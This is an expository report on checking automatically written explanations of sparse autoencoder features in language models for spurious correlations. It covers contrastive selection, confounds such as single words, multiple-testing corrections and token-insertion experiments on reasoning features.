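# Checking the explanations of sparse autoencoder features for spurious correlations

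## What a feature explanation claims

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that breaks a language model's internal state into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what neural networks do from their internal workings, use SAEs because the features are often easier to interpret than the model's own units. Each feature gets an explanation, also called a label, that describes in a few words the property the feature is supposed to represent, such as "legal language" or "step-by-step reasoning".

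An explanation may name one property when the feature responds to another that accompanies it, such as a recurring word or a prompt format. This error is easy to miss if every text used to write the label contained both. How much the error matters depends on what the label is meant to claim, which is seldom clear from the label itself.

### Activations and neurons

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Every token passes through a stack of layers. At each layer the model holds a vector for that token, typically hundreds or thousands of numbers long, whose entries are called activations. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) describe the central vector, the residual stream, as a communication channel that each layer reads from and adds its output to.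 Attention layers move information between token positions. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each token separately, and a single number inside an MLP layer is the activation of a neuron.

The texts that activate a single neuron in a language model often have nothing in common, which makes it hard to interpret a model one neuron at a time. *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, an Anthropic research summary, describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham et al., 2024) presents as a hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model that has to represent more properties than it has neurons gives each property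 a direction, which is a pattern spread over many neurons, and these directions overlap.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that neurons with a single meaning and polysemantic neurons can occur in the same layer. Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons in early layers that respond to unrelated word sequences, and neurons in middle layers that seem to represent a single property, such as whether the text is Python code. They add that existing methods cannot establish whether a neuron has only one meaning.

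Some of the apparent mixing of unrelated meanings also comes from shared word forms. A neuron that is active for both the lender and the riverside may be following the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, varied word and meaning separately in models from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. The same word with different meanings consistently produced more overlap than different words with the same meaning. They also found the effect in SAEs, where 18–36% of features blend the senses of a word. Word form is therefore a strong signal inside these models, and it is likely to affect some features that are labelled by meaning.

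### How an SAE rebuilds an activation

An SAE learns a set of overlapping directions from the activations themselves. Let h be an activation, a vector of d numbers. The encoder turns it into a longer vector z of m numbers:

z = σ(W h + c)

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. Training sets the weights W and c, and the function σ leaves most entries at zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original:

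ĥ = D z + b

Each column of the matrix D is one feature's decoder direction, the vector added to the rebuilt activation in proportion to how active the feature is. Together these directions form the dictionary. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, and dictionaries for larger models have tens or hundreds of thousands of features.

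Training minimises a loss with two parts, averaged over a large number of activations:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Ω(z)

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. Ω(z) is a sparsity penalty that grows with the amount of activity in z, and λ sets the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and a sparser code. L0 is the average number of features active on one token, typically a few dozen.

SAE designs differ mainly in how they keep L0 down. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) describes the main ones in a common notation. A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero and penalises the sum of the rest, which also shrinks values that should stay large. TopK keeps the k largest values on each token and zeroes the others. BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n tokens, so some tokens can use more features than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for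 each feature, zeroes the values below it, and penalises the number of active features directly. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) treats BatchTopK and JumpReLU as the state of the art.

The loss used to train a sparse autoencoder has no term for meaning, and the explanations of its features are added after training, from outside the autoencoder. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat good reconstruction and the recovery of some intended structure as separate results. Training may combine two concepts that often occur together into one feature. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the same activity can be decomposed in more than one way, so there is no single correct dictionary to find.

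### From activating texts to a label

A hundred thousand features are too many for people to explain by hand, so other language models do it. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe the now usual method in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They run the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of text, in stretches of 256 tokens, and record where each feature is active. For each feature, they show a second language model, the explainer, 40 activating excerpts of 32 tokens each. The prompt highlights the active tokens and lists how strongly the feature fired on them. The explainer then writes a short description of the feature.

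In their illustration, the excerpts include "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and the resulting label describes prepositions and verbs of movement or change, often a return or reversal. Another model, the scorer, gets this label and a mixture of activating and non-activating excerpts, and has to tell which are which. The better it does, the higher the explanation's score. Scorers differ in what they predict. Those in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) are prompted for an activation strength from 0 to 10, a yes or no on a whole text, or a yes or no on marked tokens.

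The procedure is cheap (Paulo and colleagues put the explanation step at $200 for a million features) and often gives sensible labels. But an explainer that sees 32 tokens at a time cannot detect a property that only shows over a page. It can also only describe what the excerpts have in common, so if all 40 share two properties, it has to pick one with no information in the excerpts about which is right.

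The standard method relates a feature to the model's input text, but some features are more clearly connected to the output text. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation, although no simple description fits the inputs that activate it. The label "reputation" would correctly describe the feature's effect on the output but would be little help in predicting when the feature activates.

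### Four claims under one label

Someone who relies on the label "negative sentiment" for a feature could mean that the feature fires on negative texts and not on others. They could also mean that its activation helps predict an outcome, such as whether a review gave one star. A third possible meaning is that the model uses the feature when it judges the tone of a text, and a fourth is that increasing the feature's activation will make the model write more negatively.

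Lamsiyah and colleagues separate these claims into feature description, prediction or diagnosis, mechanistic role, and task control, and specify the evidence each would need. Their criteria, slightly shortened, are below. A hard negative is a test text that resembles the activating examples but does not activate the feature.

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
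| The label describes when the feature fires | Selected activating examples only | The label predicts activation on unseen texts, both positive and negative | The label survives hard negatives and counterexamples, and separates the feature from similar ones |
| The feature helps to predict an outcome | A correlation in the training data | Performance on held-out data, against a relevant baseline | Tests of generalisation and calibration, equal supervision for the baseline, checks for confounding and data leakage |
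| The model computes with the named variable | Features that fire together, or changes in behaviour without adequate controls | A targeted intervention with the predicted effect on behaviour | Texts that differ in the relevant meaning, controls for reconstruction error, tests of alternative pathways |
| The feature is a handle for control | A few chosen successes | Improvement over a baseline, with a check on other capabilities | Matched feature selection and control baselines, and tests of robustness, side effects and persistence |

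The rows are easy to mistake for rungs of a ladder. They aren't one: strong evidence in one row can leave another row empty.

The most common mismatch is between prediction and mechanism. Hu and colleagues distinguish information that a network represents from information that it uses. A property can be readable from the activations yet play no part in producing the behaviour, and they cite work in which models encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not require. So a feature that predicts the star rating well may reflect information that the model represents but doesn't use. Unlike the other claims, a claim about prediction also needs a comparison with a simple classifier trained on the raw activations. If the classifier does just as well, the feature may still be convenient, but the SAE has not improved the prediction.

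Control isn't enough to establish mechanism, even though it seems closer to mechanism because it involves changing the model and watching the result. Lamsiyah and colleagues show this with a toy case built on an earlier argument by Makelov and others. An activation has three coordinates, and the output is the sum of the second and third. On input A, the activation is (2, 0, 1) and the output is 1. On input B, the activation is (0, 0, 0) and the output is 0. The first coordinate distinguishes the inputs but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output but is zero on both inputs. The third accounts for the difference in output.

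If we now replace B's component along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 with A's, B's activation becomes (1, 1, 0) and its output becomes 1, exactly as on A. The intervention has worked by the usual standard, but the third coordinate has not changed. The edit used a signal in a coordinate that the model ignores to activate one that is normally inactive. Someone who had labeled that direction could use it to control the output, but would have a false account of how the model computes it.

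Failed interventions can also mislead. When a researcher removes a component, later parts of the network can partly compensate, as Hu and colleagues note for attention heads, so a feature that the model uses may look dispensable. A clean effect shows that the behaviour depends on the component, which Hu and colleagues call causal relevance, but several accounts of what the component does may fit the same effect.

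Claims about control can depend on the setting in which they are tested. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment on the model Gemma-2-2B in which amplifying a group of sentiment features raised the F1 score for sentiment classification (out of 100) by 37 points under one prompt template and by 3 points under another. A claim that a feature controls sentiment is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the prompt.

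### Spurious correlation

The phrase "spurious correlation" is common in work on text classifiers, and people use it loosely. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) describes the shared intuition that some properties of a text are useful in the training data but unreliable in general, and notes that formal definitions are often missing. This report uses a narrower sense for SAE features. The concept is the property that the explanation names. A cue is a surface property, such as a word, a format or a position, that tends to accompany the concept. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a concept that depends on a cue and disappears when the cue and the concept occur separately.

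*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "wait" as its example, because models often write it when they reason step by step. In an illustration with invented numbers, 900 of 1,000 reasoning texts and 20 of 1,000 other texts contain "wait", and a feature fires on exactly the texts that contain the word. It fires on 90% of the reasoning texts and 2% of the others, so it looks like an excellent reasoning detector. But splitting the texts by whether they contain "wait" shows that the feature fires on every text with the word and on none without it, whether or not the text involves reasoning.

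| | Reasoning texts | Other texts |
|---|---|---|
| With "wait" | fires on 900 of 900 | fires on 20 of 20 |
| Without "wait" | fires on 0 of 100 | fires on 0 of 980 |
| All texts | fires on 900 of 1,000 | fires on 20 of 1,000 |

Within each of the first two rows, the feature fires at the same rate whether or not a text contains reasoning. The whole gap between 90% and 2% arises because "wait" is more common in reasoning texts. If the feature is labelled "reasoning", the 20 other texts with "wait" are false positives (the feature fires but the concept is absent), and the 100 reasoning texts without "wait" are false negatives (the concept is present but the feature doesn't fire).

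The usual labelling method would probably not catch this error. If the explainer is given 40 excerpts drawn at random from the 920 activating texts, about 39 will come from reasoning texts, and all 40 will contain "wait". A scorer that uses the label "reasoning" and identifies reasoning perfectly would correctly predict whether the feature activates on 1,880 of the 2,000 texts (94%). The other 120 texts (6%) could expose the error, but a small random test may include only a few of them.

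What this kind of contrast can show depends heavily on the comparison examples. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of searching for a "politician" signal. If the data contain only the names of politicians and of other people, the search cannot distinguish a signal for politicians from one for political content in general. If the data contain politicians' names and random tokens, it cannot distinguish a signal for politicians from one for people in general. Similarly, comparing reasoning texts with ordinary web texts in which "wait" is rare cannot distinguish a feature for reasoning from one for the word "wait".

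Ma and colleagues turn this into three requirements for a genuine reasoning feature. It must fire reliably on reasoning and much less on other text, which the "wait" feature does. It must not fire on other text that contains phrases typical of reasoning, where the "wait" feature fails on all 20 texts. And it must keep firing when reasoning is reworded without changing the logic, which the 100 texts where the "wait" feature did not fire suggest it would not. They also offer a reason to expect SAEs to favour features for fixed words. The sparsity penalty discourages using many directions at once, which reasoning would need because it varies in wording and structure, whereas a fixed word takes up only one.

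A feature that detects a word is still a sound feature, and it may well be useful to the model. Lamsiyah and colleagues observe that a lexical feature need not keep activating when the word is replaced; only a claim about meaning requires that. The cue can also be relevant to the concept. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) separates cues that have no bearing on the right answer, such as punctuation in a review, from cues whose effect depends on context, such as negation words, which even an ideal reader has to use. "Wait" could be of the second kind, since in a chain of reasoning it sometimes marks a real change of mind. But the feature's activation does not distinguish that use from a sentence about waiting for a bus.

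Here too, the evidence supports the four claims to different degrees. "Reasoning" is false as a description of when the feature fires. The feature is still a good predictor on this collection, as long as the word "wait" stays unevenly distributed. It may also be useful for changing the model's output. Ma and colleagues point out that steering such a feature (adding to its activation) can make the model write "wait" more often, and that more reflective-looking text may follow because the model already tends to continue that way after the word. That would not be evidence that the model reasons with the feature. "The word 'wait'" is a more accurate label, since the feature fires on all 920 texts that contain the word and on none of the 1,080 that don't.

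## Choosing features and examples to test

A researcher looking for features of reasoning or negative sentiment uses a program to rank every feature in the dictionary, then reads examples for the top-ranked ones. Either step can introduce a spurious correlation before any checking begins. The ranking reflects every difference between the texts compared, and the examples are usually the texts from one dataset that activate the feature most strongly.

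### Contrastive selection

Contrastive selection ranks features by how differently they activate on two sets of texts, one with the concept and one without it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, use it to find candidate reasoning features. One corpus contains reasoning text, such as answers in which a model writes out its steps (chain of thought), and the other contains text without reasoning. They run both through the model and its SAE. For each feature i and text x, they keep only the highest activation on any token t:

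a_i(x) = max_t f_i(x, t)

Each feature now has one number per text. Cohen's d measures how far apart the two groups of numbers lie:

d_i = (ā_R − ā_N) / s

s = √( [(n_R − 1) s_R² + (n_N − 1) s_N²] / (n_R + n_N − 2) )

Here ā_R and ā_N are the feature's means on the reasoning texts and on the other texts, s_R and s_N are the standard deviations, and n_R and n_N are the numbers of texts. Dividing by the pooled standard deviation s puts features with large and small activations on the same scale. By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Ma and colleagues keep the 100 features with the highest d. They got consistent results when they ranked features by the ratio of firing frequencies or by ROC-AUC, the probability that a random reasoning text has a higher value than a random other text.

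The invented "wait" feature from the previous section scores very well on this measure. If its activation counts as 1 where it fires and 0 where it doesn't, the means are 0.90 for reasoning texts and 0.02 for the others, the pooled standard deviation is 0.23, and d is about 3.8. A feature that really does follow reasoning, but misses 30% of it and fires by mistake on 2% of the other texts, would have a d of about 2.0. The word detector ranks higher because, in these corpora, the word identifies reasoning texts more reliably than the imperfect reasoning feature does.

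### Topic, length and style

A high d doesn't show which difference between the two corpora the feature responds to. Ma and colleagues point out that chain-of-thought answers differ from direct answers in vocabulary and style as well as in reasoning. The corpora may also differ in topic. If the reasoning corpus consists of mathematics problems and the other of encyclopedia articles, features for digits and equations will rank high.

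The effect of text length is harder to see. Ma and colleagues take the maximum partly to make the result less sensitive to length, and this does prevent a long text from accumulating a large total. But a longer text still gives the feature more chances to fire. A feature that fires at random on one token in 1,000 will fire in about 5% of 50-token texts and about 63% of 1,000-token texts. Such a feature would look like a strong detector of anything that people write about at length.

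Matching the corpora helps rule out spurious correlations, but only those caused by differences that somebody thought of. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) sort their prompts into groups with the same task, answer and length. When the groups are pooled, differences between them account for most of the typical coefficient that links a feature's activation to the model's output. The paper's main result is that feature discovery scores do not determine what changing a feature does to the output.

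### Chance findings

A feature can also appear related to a concept by chance. Unlike a difference caused by a confound, a chance difference shrinks as more texts are added. Chance matters for SAEs because they have so many features. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the feature is unrelated to the concept. Testing 16,384 features at p < 0.01 therefore yields about 164 findings (16,384 × 0.01) even if none of the features is related to the concept. If 400 features pass, around 40% of them may have passed by chance.

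A ranking without p-values has the same weakness. With 100 texts in each corpus, Cohen's d for an unrelated feature varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.14. The largest of 16,384 such values will be around 0.56 if the features vary independently. By convention that is a medium effect, but here it arises by chance alone.

The Bonferroni correction divides the p-value threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the probability of even one false finding below 5%. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) uses it to look for features of the small model GPT-2 that correlate with whether an answer is correct. With 24,576 features, the threshold drops from 0.05 to about 0.000002, and 307 features pass. The strongest correlation is only 0.238, which accounts for less than 6% of the variation, so a feature can pass this very strict test and still be a poor detector.

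Someone who is only collecting candidates can usually tolerate a few false ones. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false findings among the features reported, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps it below a chosen level q. The procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most qk/m, and reports the first k features. With 16,384 features, q = 0.1 and k = 200, the cut-off is about 0.0012. About 20 features would fall below that value by chance, a tenth of the 200 reported. The guarantee requires the tests to be independent, or dependent in a particular positive way. Features that fire together or exclude each other may not meet this condition.

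### Knockoffs

Model-X knockoffs control the FDR while allowing for correlated features. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied them to an SAE with 32,768 features, trained on the model Pythia-70M, to find features related to the positive or negative sentiment of 4,096 sentences from film reviews. The method has five steps.

1. Keep the 512 features with the highest average activation, because estimating their correlations reliably takes more texts than features.
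2. Generate a knockoff for each feature, which is an artificial column of activations. The knockoffs imitate the correlations among the real features, but the program creates them without looking at the sentiment labels.
3. Train one classifier to predict sentiment from all 1,024 columns, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful columns to zero.
4. For each feature j, subtract the size of the knockoff's weight from the size of the feature's own: W_j = |β_j| − |β̃_j|.
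5. Select every feature whose W_j reaches a threshold τ.

A feature that adds nothing to the prediction is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of features at or below −t is therefore an estimate of how many features at or above t got there by luck. The threshold is the smallest t that keeps the estimated share of lucky ones within q:

(1 + #{j : W_j ≤ −t}) / max(1, #{j : W_j ≥ t}) ≤ q

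With q = 0.1, Enkhbayar's threshold was 0.158, which selected 129 of the 512 features. The ratio stays within 0.1 only if at most 11 features had a W of −0.158 or less.

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the highly active features carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The claim about the 75% does not follow, because a feature can also miss the threshold when the sample is too small or when another feature carries the same information. The guarantee behind the 25% depends on how well a Gaussian distribution fits the SAE activations, because Enkhbayar drew the knockoffs from a Gaussian, and SAE activations are mostly zero and never negative.

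Keeping the 512 most active features discards over 98% of the dictionary, including rare features, which are often the most specific. The feature with the highest W fires on 74% of the sentences. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a worse case, in which ranking by raw firing frequency returned features that were always on and all had "the" as their top token.

### Tests that allow early stopping

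An ordinary test requires a sample size fixed in advance. A researcher who recomputes the p-value after every batch of texts, and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05, will report false findings more than 5% of the time. Anytime-valid tests avoid this by using e-values. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) defines an e-value as a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if there is no effect. It then behaves like the winnings from a fair bet, where someone who starts with 1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. *Anytime Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X* (2022) describes the sequential version, which updates the e-value as data arrive and reports an effect once it passes 1/α. This keeps the false positive rate within α no matter when the researcher stops.

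Khera (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, applies this to SAEs. For each candidate feature, Khera accumulates evidence from paired ablations on whether the behaviour depends on the feature. Khera then uses e-BH, a version of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values, which controls the FDR regardless of how the features depend on each other. With K candidates, e-BH reports the k features with the highest e-values, where k is the largest number for which the k-th highest e-value is at least K/(kα).

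The test case was indirect object identification, where a typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the correct continuation is "Mary". From 89 candidate features of GPT-2 small, the method selected six at α = 0.05, so each had an e-value of about 297 or more. Gaussian knockoffs selected none on the same data, but the comparison is slightly unfair to them because they test whether a feature's activations predict a label, not whether the model depends on the feature. Khera notes that five of the six features have published interpretations that fit the task. This is encouraging about the selection, but it assumes the interpretations are correct, so it isn't evidence for them.

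### A real association with the wrong explanation

These corrections all guard against reporting a feature that has no relation to the corpus, label or output in question, but none of them removes a confound. They wouldn't exclude the "wait" feature, because it is related to the reasoning corpus. In the invented example, its mean differs between the corpora by 84 standard errors, and collecting more texts of the same kind would increase that number. Knockoffs do somewhat more, since they test whether a feature adds information beyond the other features in the set. This may eliminate a feature that merely duplicates the word detector, but not the word detector itself.

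In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave GPT-2 small 300 indirect-object prompts, of which it failed 61, and compared the activations of 24,576 features on failed and successful prompts. They corrected for multiple comparisons with the Holm method, a refinement of Bonferroni that also limits the probability of any false finding. They chose it over Benjamini–Hochberg because they planned to examine each surviving feature alongside its label. Of the 146 features that survived, the strongest had a d of 2.93 and a label about cryptographic keys. The initial interpretation was that a representation of encryption interferes with the task.

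Each prompt mentioned one of eight objects, and 45 mentioned "the keys". The feature fired on those 45 and barely fired on the rest. GPT-2 small failed 42 of the 45 and 19 of the other 255. So the feature does correlate with failure, but the correlation comes from one ordinary noun, and the feature's label describes the wrong meaning of that noun.

When Moghadasi and Ghaderi repeated the analysis without the 45 prompts, the number of significant features fell from 146 to five. Some of that drop comes from having only 19 failures left to analyse, but the largest d also fell, from 2.93 to about 1.40. They then generated new sets of prompts from different random seeds. GPT-2 small failed at least 75% of the prompts with "the keys" in all five sets, including the original, but the "cryptographic keys" feature ranked first in only one. Which feature ranks first therefore depends partly on chance,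 even though the model's trouble with the word is stable.

Removing a confound requires knowing how the data were produced. *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) handles chance and confounding separately. It compares how often features fire on two sets of protein sequences, using an FDR cut-off of 0.001 to limit chance differences. A separate rule discards any feature that, in at least half of its firings, peaks within two positions of the end of a sequence. Those ends exist because the researchers cut the sequences out of longer proteins, which they could not have learned from a p-value.

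### What the strongest examples leave out

A person or an explainer very often reads only the texts with the highest activations. If a feature fires on 10,000 tokens, the top 40 are 0.4% of them. A feature that responds strongly to contracts and weakly to all formal prose will therefore look like a contract feature. The examples are also limited to what the dataset contains, so a feature that responds to both contracts and chess notation will look like a contract feature if the dataset has no chess notation.

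Before SAEs were used on language models, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that the concept a neuron seems to encode can depend on the dataset. They took neurons from BERT, an early language model, and collected the ten sentences that activated each one most in each of four corpora. Annotators who did not know the condition then looked for a pattern in each set of ten. A neuron often seemed to encode a single simple concept within one corpus, but the annotators found about 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across all four.

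Random directions in BERT's activation space looked just as meaningful as the neurons, even though nothing had selected them for meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of the space and partly to the corpora, each of which covers a narrow range of English sentences. If similar sentences lie close together, the ten furthest along any direction will tend to resemble each other, and a reader will find a label that seems to fit them.

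SAEs reduce the mixing of meanings but don't eliminate it. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) lists the 80 most active units for each of several concepts and measures how much the lists overlap. The lists overlap less for SAE features than for the model's own neurons, and less with 65,000 features than with 16,000, but some overlap remains. Some of that overlap could be harmless, since a feature for a very common word would appear on every list. Labels tend not to show the mixing that remains. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi write in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025) that automatic explanations are often too broad and fail to account for multiple meanings.

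Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give the example of a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A label that names only Socrates is wrong, but a random sample of test texts will probably mention neither. The label will then appear perfect, because it correctly predicts that the feature won't fire on any of them.

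Their alternative sorts texts by whether the feature's activation is low, medium or high, then has a language model order one text from each group using only the explanation. Guessing would get the order right one time in six. To check the method, they swapped high and medium activation in the explanations of 80 synthetic features. The method scored the correct explanation higher than the swapped one for all 80, while yes-or-no scoring did so for at most 22.

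Across more than 600 SAEs, the quarter of features that contribute most to the total activation scored 61.8% on this test, against 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small, and Zhang and Wang did not find it significant in two of the seven architectures, Gated and JumpReLU. Still, it is evidence against assuming that the features that contribute most are the easiest to label. A low score doesn't prove that a feature has several meanings, since an explanation can name the right concept but omit how strongly the feature fires. Tests on 210 synthetic SAEs help with this because their concepts are known, and in those tests the dominant features were again less likely to fire within a single concept.

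### Sampling and splitting the texts

To avoid one-sided examples, an evaluator can read texts from the whole range of activations. This involves sorting the texts on which the feature fires by activation, dividing them into groups of equal size, and reading the same number from each. Zhang and Wang prefer these quantiles to equal steps between zero and the maximum, because a single extreme value can put nearly all the other texts in the lowest step. A larger sample is also more likely to include rare meanings. If a second meaning accounts for 5% of a feature's firings, the chance that a random sample contains no example of it is 60% with ten texts and 13% with 40. If that meaning only produces weak activations, it will never appear in a list of the top 40.

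Testing a feature on a second dataset guards against the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found, and they advise using several datasets. The second dataset should differ in genre and format from the one used to write the label. If a "legal language" feature fires on recipes in the second dataset, the label described the text in the first dataset rather than the feature.

Selection and testing also need separate texts. On fresh texts, the lucky feature's d of 0.56 will usually fall back towards zero. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) states the general rule that a test must not run on the data used to choose it. Guo and colleagues select features on 7,063 prompts and evaluate them on another 1,755. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* uses 60% of its 1,200 sequences to train the SAE, 20% to score features and 20% for the final test.

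Rare features need a large held-out set. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, the top tokens of the twelve features that initially looked most selective occurred only 3 to 29 times in the held-out text, too few for the planned interventions. A feature that fires on one token in 100,000 needs about 10 million held-out tokens to give 100 examples.

A random split also leaves every confound in place, because both parts contain it. The "cryptographic keys" feature would pass a held-out test on new prompts with the same eight objects. The test would expose the confound only if it included prompts about encryption that avoid the word "key" and prompts about house keys.

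## Checking for word cues

The "cryptographic keys" label failed because of a single noun, which the researchers could identify because their prompts mentioned only eight objects. In ordinary text, thousands of words could cause the same mistake. Researchers can test a suspected word directly by inserting it into text that lacks the concept and seeing whether the feature fires. Ma and colleagues did this for supposed reasoning features in a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. For features that the inserted words did not trigger, they then had a language model look for counterexamples.

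### The candidate features

Claims about reasoning features often start from the words a model uses. *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* observes that reasoning models use vocabulary associated with human reasoning, and it scores SAE features by whether they are active when that vocabulary appears. A feature that scores well may represent the reasoning or only the vocabulary.

Ma and colleagues test each of their three requirements for a genuine reasoning feature separately. They use contrastive selection to test whether the feature fires mainly on reasoning (reasoning specificity), insert words to test whether typical phrases are enough to trigger it (non-spurious correlation), and use counterexamples mainly to test whether it still fires after rewording (semantic invariance).

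The main experiments use Gemma-3-12B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B-Instruct at layers 17, 22 and 27, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B at layer 19. The reasoning texts come from either s1K-1.1, which contains hard mathematics problems with solutions, or General Inquiry, which contains questions and reasoned answers on many subjects. Pairing each of the seven model and layer combinations with each dataset gives 14 configurations. Three more models add six, and two other ways of ranking the features add two, for a total of 22. In each configuration, Ma and colleagues compared 1,000 reasoning texts with 1,000 passages of general text. The average Cohen's d of the top 100 features ranged from 0.675 to 1.043 in the main experiments.

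At the six Gemma-3 layers, the top 100 features for mathematics and the top 100 for General Inquiry had only 11 to 32 in common. This gives some reason to doubt that the listed features represent reasoning in general. Such a feature should rank high on both lists, although it could fall just outside the top 100 on one.

Each text was only 64 tokens long. The paper's appendix describes this as truncation, which would mean that the reasoning texts are mostly the openings of much longer solutions. Openings contain many announcements such as "First, I need to" and little completed reasoning. A feature that detects errors made several paragraphs earlier would have had little chance of reaching the top 100.

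### Inserting words into ordinary text

For each candidate, Ma and colleagues average the feature's activation over every occurrence of each token in the reasoning texts, then rank the tokens. They do the same for sequences of two and three tokens. They insert high-ranking items into 500 ordinary texts and compare the activations with those on 500 ordinary texts without insertions. There are eight insertion strategies, of three kinds:

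- **Single tokens:** three of the feature's top ten tokens go at the front of the text, at intervals through it, in place of random words, or in as a comma-separated list.
- **N-grams:** two of the top two-token sequences, or one of the top three-token sequences, go in at random positions.
- **Tokens with context:** a top token goes in together with the tokens that often precede it.

The strategy with the largest effect determines the feature's class.

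| Class | Cohen's d, with and without insertion | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | below 0.01 |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | below 0.01 |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | below 0.05 |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2 | or 0.05 and above |

Effects in the weak class are very small. If activations followed a normal distribution, a d of 0.2 would mean that a random text with inserted words activates the feature more strongly than a random text without them 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the words had no effect. A d of 0.8 would correspond to 71%.

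In each of the 14 main configurations, between 45% and 90% of the top 100 features were at least weakly token-driven. Across all 14, 1,036 of 1,400 features (74%) were at least weakly token-driven, and 614 (44% of the 1,400) were in the strongest class. The table shows the percentage in the strongest class, followed by the percentage in any of the three token-driven classes.

| Model and layer | s1K-1.1: strongest / any | General Inquiry: strongest / any |
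|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 17 | 54 / 79 | 47 / 83 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 23 / 45 | 33 / 56 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 27 | 38 / 75 | 29 / 64 |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 17 | 58 / 90 | 46 / 79 |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 22 | 63 / 90 | 47 / 78 |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 27 | 66 / 89 | 39 / 72 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, layer 19 | 46 / 77 | 25 / 59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 37 / 83 | 26 / 67 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 21 | 8 / 46 | 6 / 43 |
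| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 2 / 56 | 1 / 43 |

The abstract gives a range of 45–90% for all 22 configurations, but the figures for the Gemma-2 models go as low as 43%, and the two alternative rankings give 95% and 96%. More importantly, a few words are enough to strongly activate around half of the candidates in Gemma-3-4B, while hardly any candidates in the two Gemma-2 models activate strongly, and most of those that count as token-driven are in the weak class.

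In Gemma-3-4B at layer 27, inserting words from the mathematics texts had an average effect of 1.471, while the average difference between the mathematics texts and ordinary text was 0.888. The insertion effect was the larger of the two in eight of the 14 main configurations. "Reasoning" is a poor label for a feature that responds more to three inserted words than to real reasoning.

Results were more mixed for Gemma-3-12B at layer 22 on mathematics, the configuration with the fewest token-driven features. The inserted words reproduced the strongest activations much better than the typical ones. They raised the average activation from 416.5 to 549.8, close to the 558.3 on reasoning texts, which Ma and colleagues describe as parity. The median rose only from 26.2 to 68.5, compared with 144.2 on reasoning texts.

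Chance adds very little to the count, even though each feature is classified by the strongest of its eight effects. With 500 texts on each side, the d of an unaffected feature has a standard deviation of about 0.06, so the weak class's threshold of 0.2 is more than three standard deviations from zero. Fewer than 1% of unaffected features would reach that threshold by chance on at least one of the eight effects.

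The lack of control words is a bigger problem. Ma and colleagues don't report inserting other tokens, so we can't tell the effect of these particular words from the effect of disturbing the text. Any three stray tokens at the front make an ungrammatical opening, so a feature that responds to odd openings would count as token-driven. Putting the tokens at the front was the most effective strategy for 69.7% of features in Gemma-3-12B at layer 22. Disturbing the text probably doesn't explain the largest effects, but it could explain some of the weak ones.

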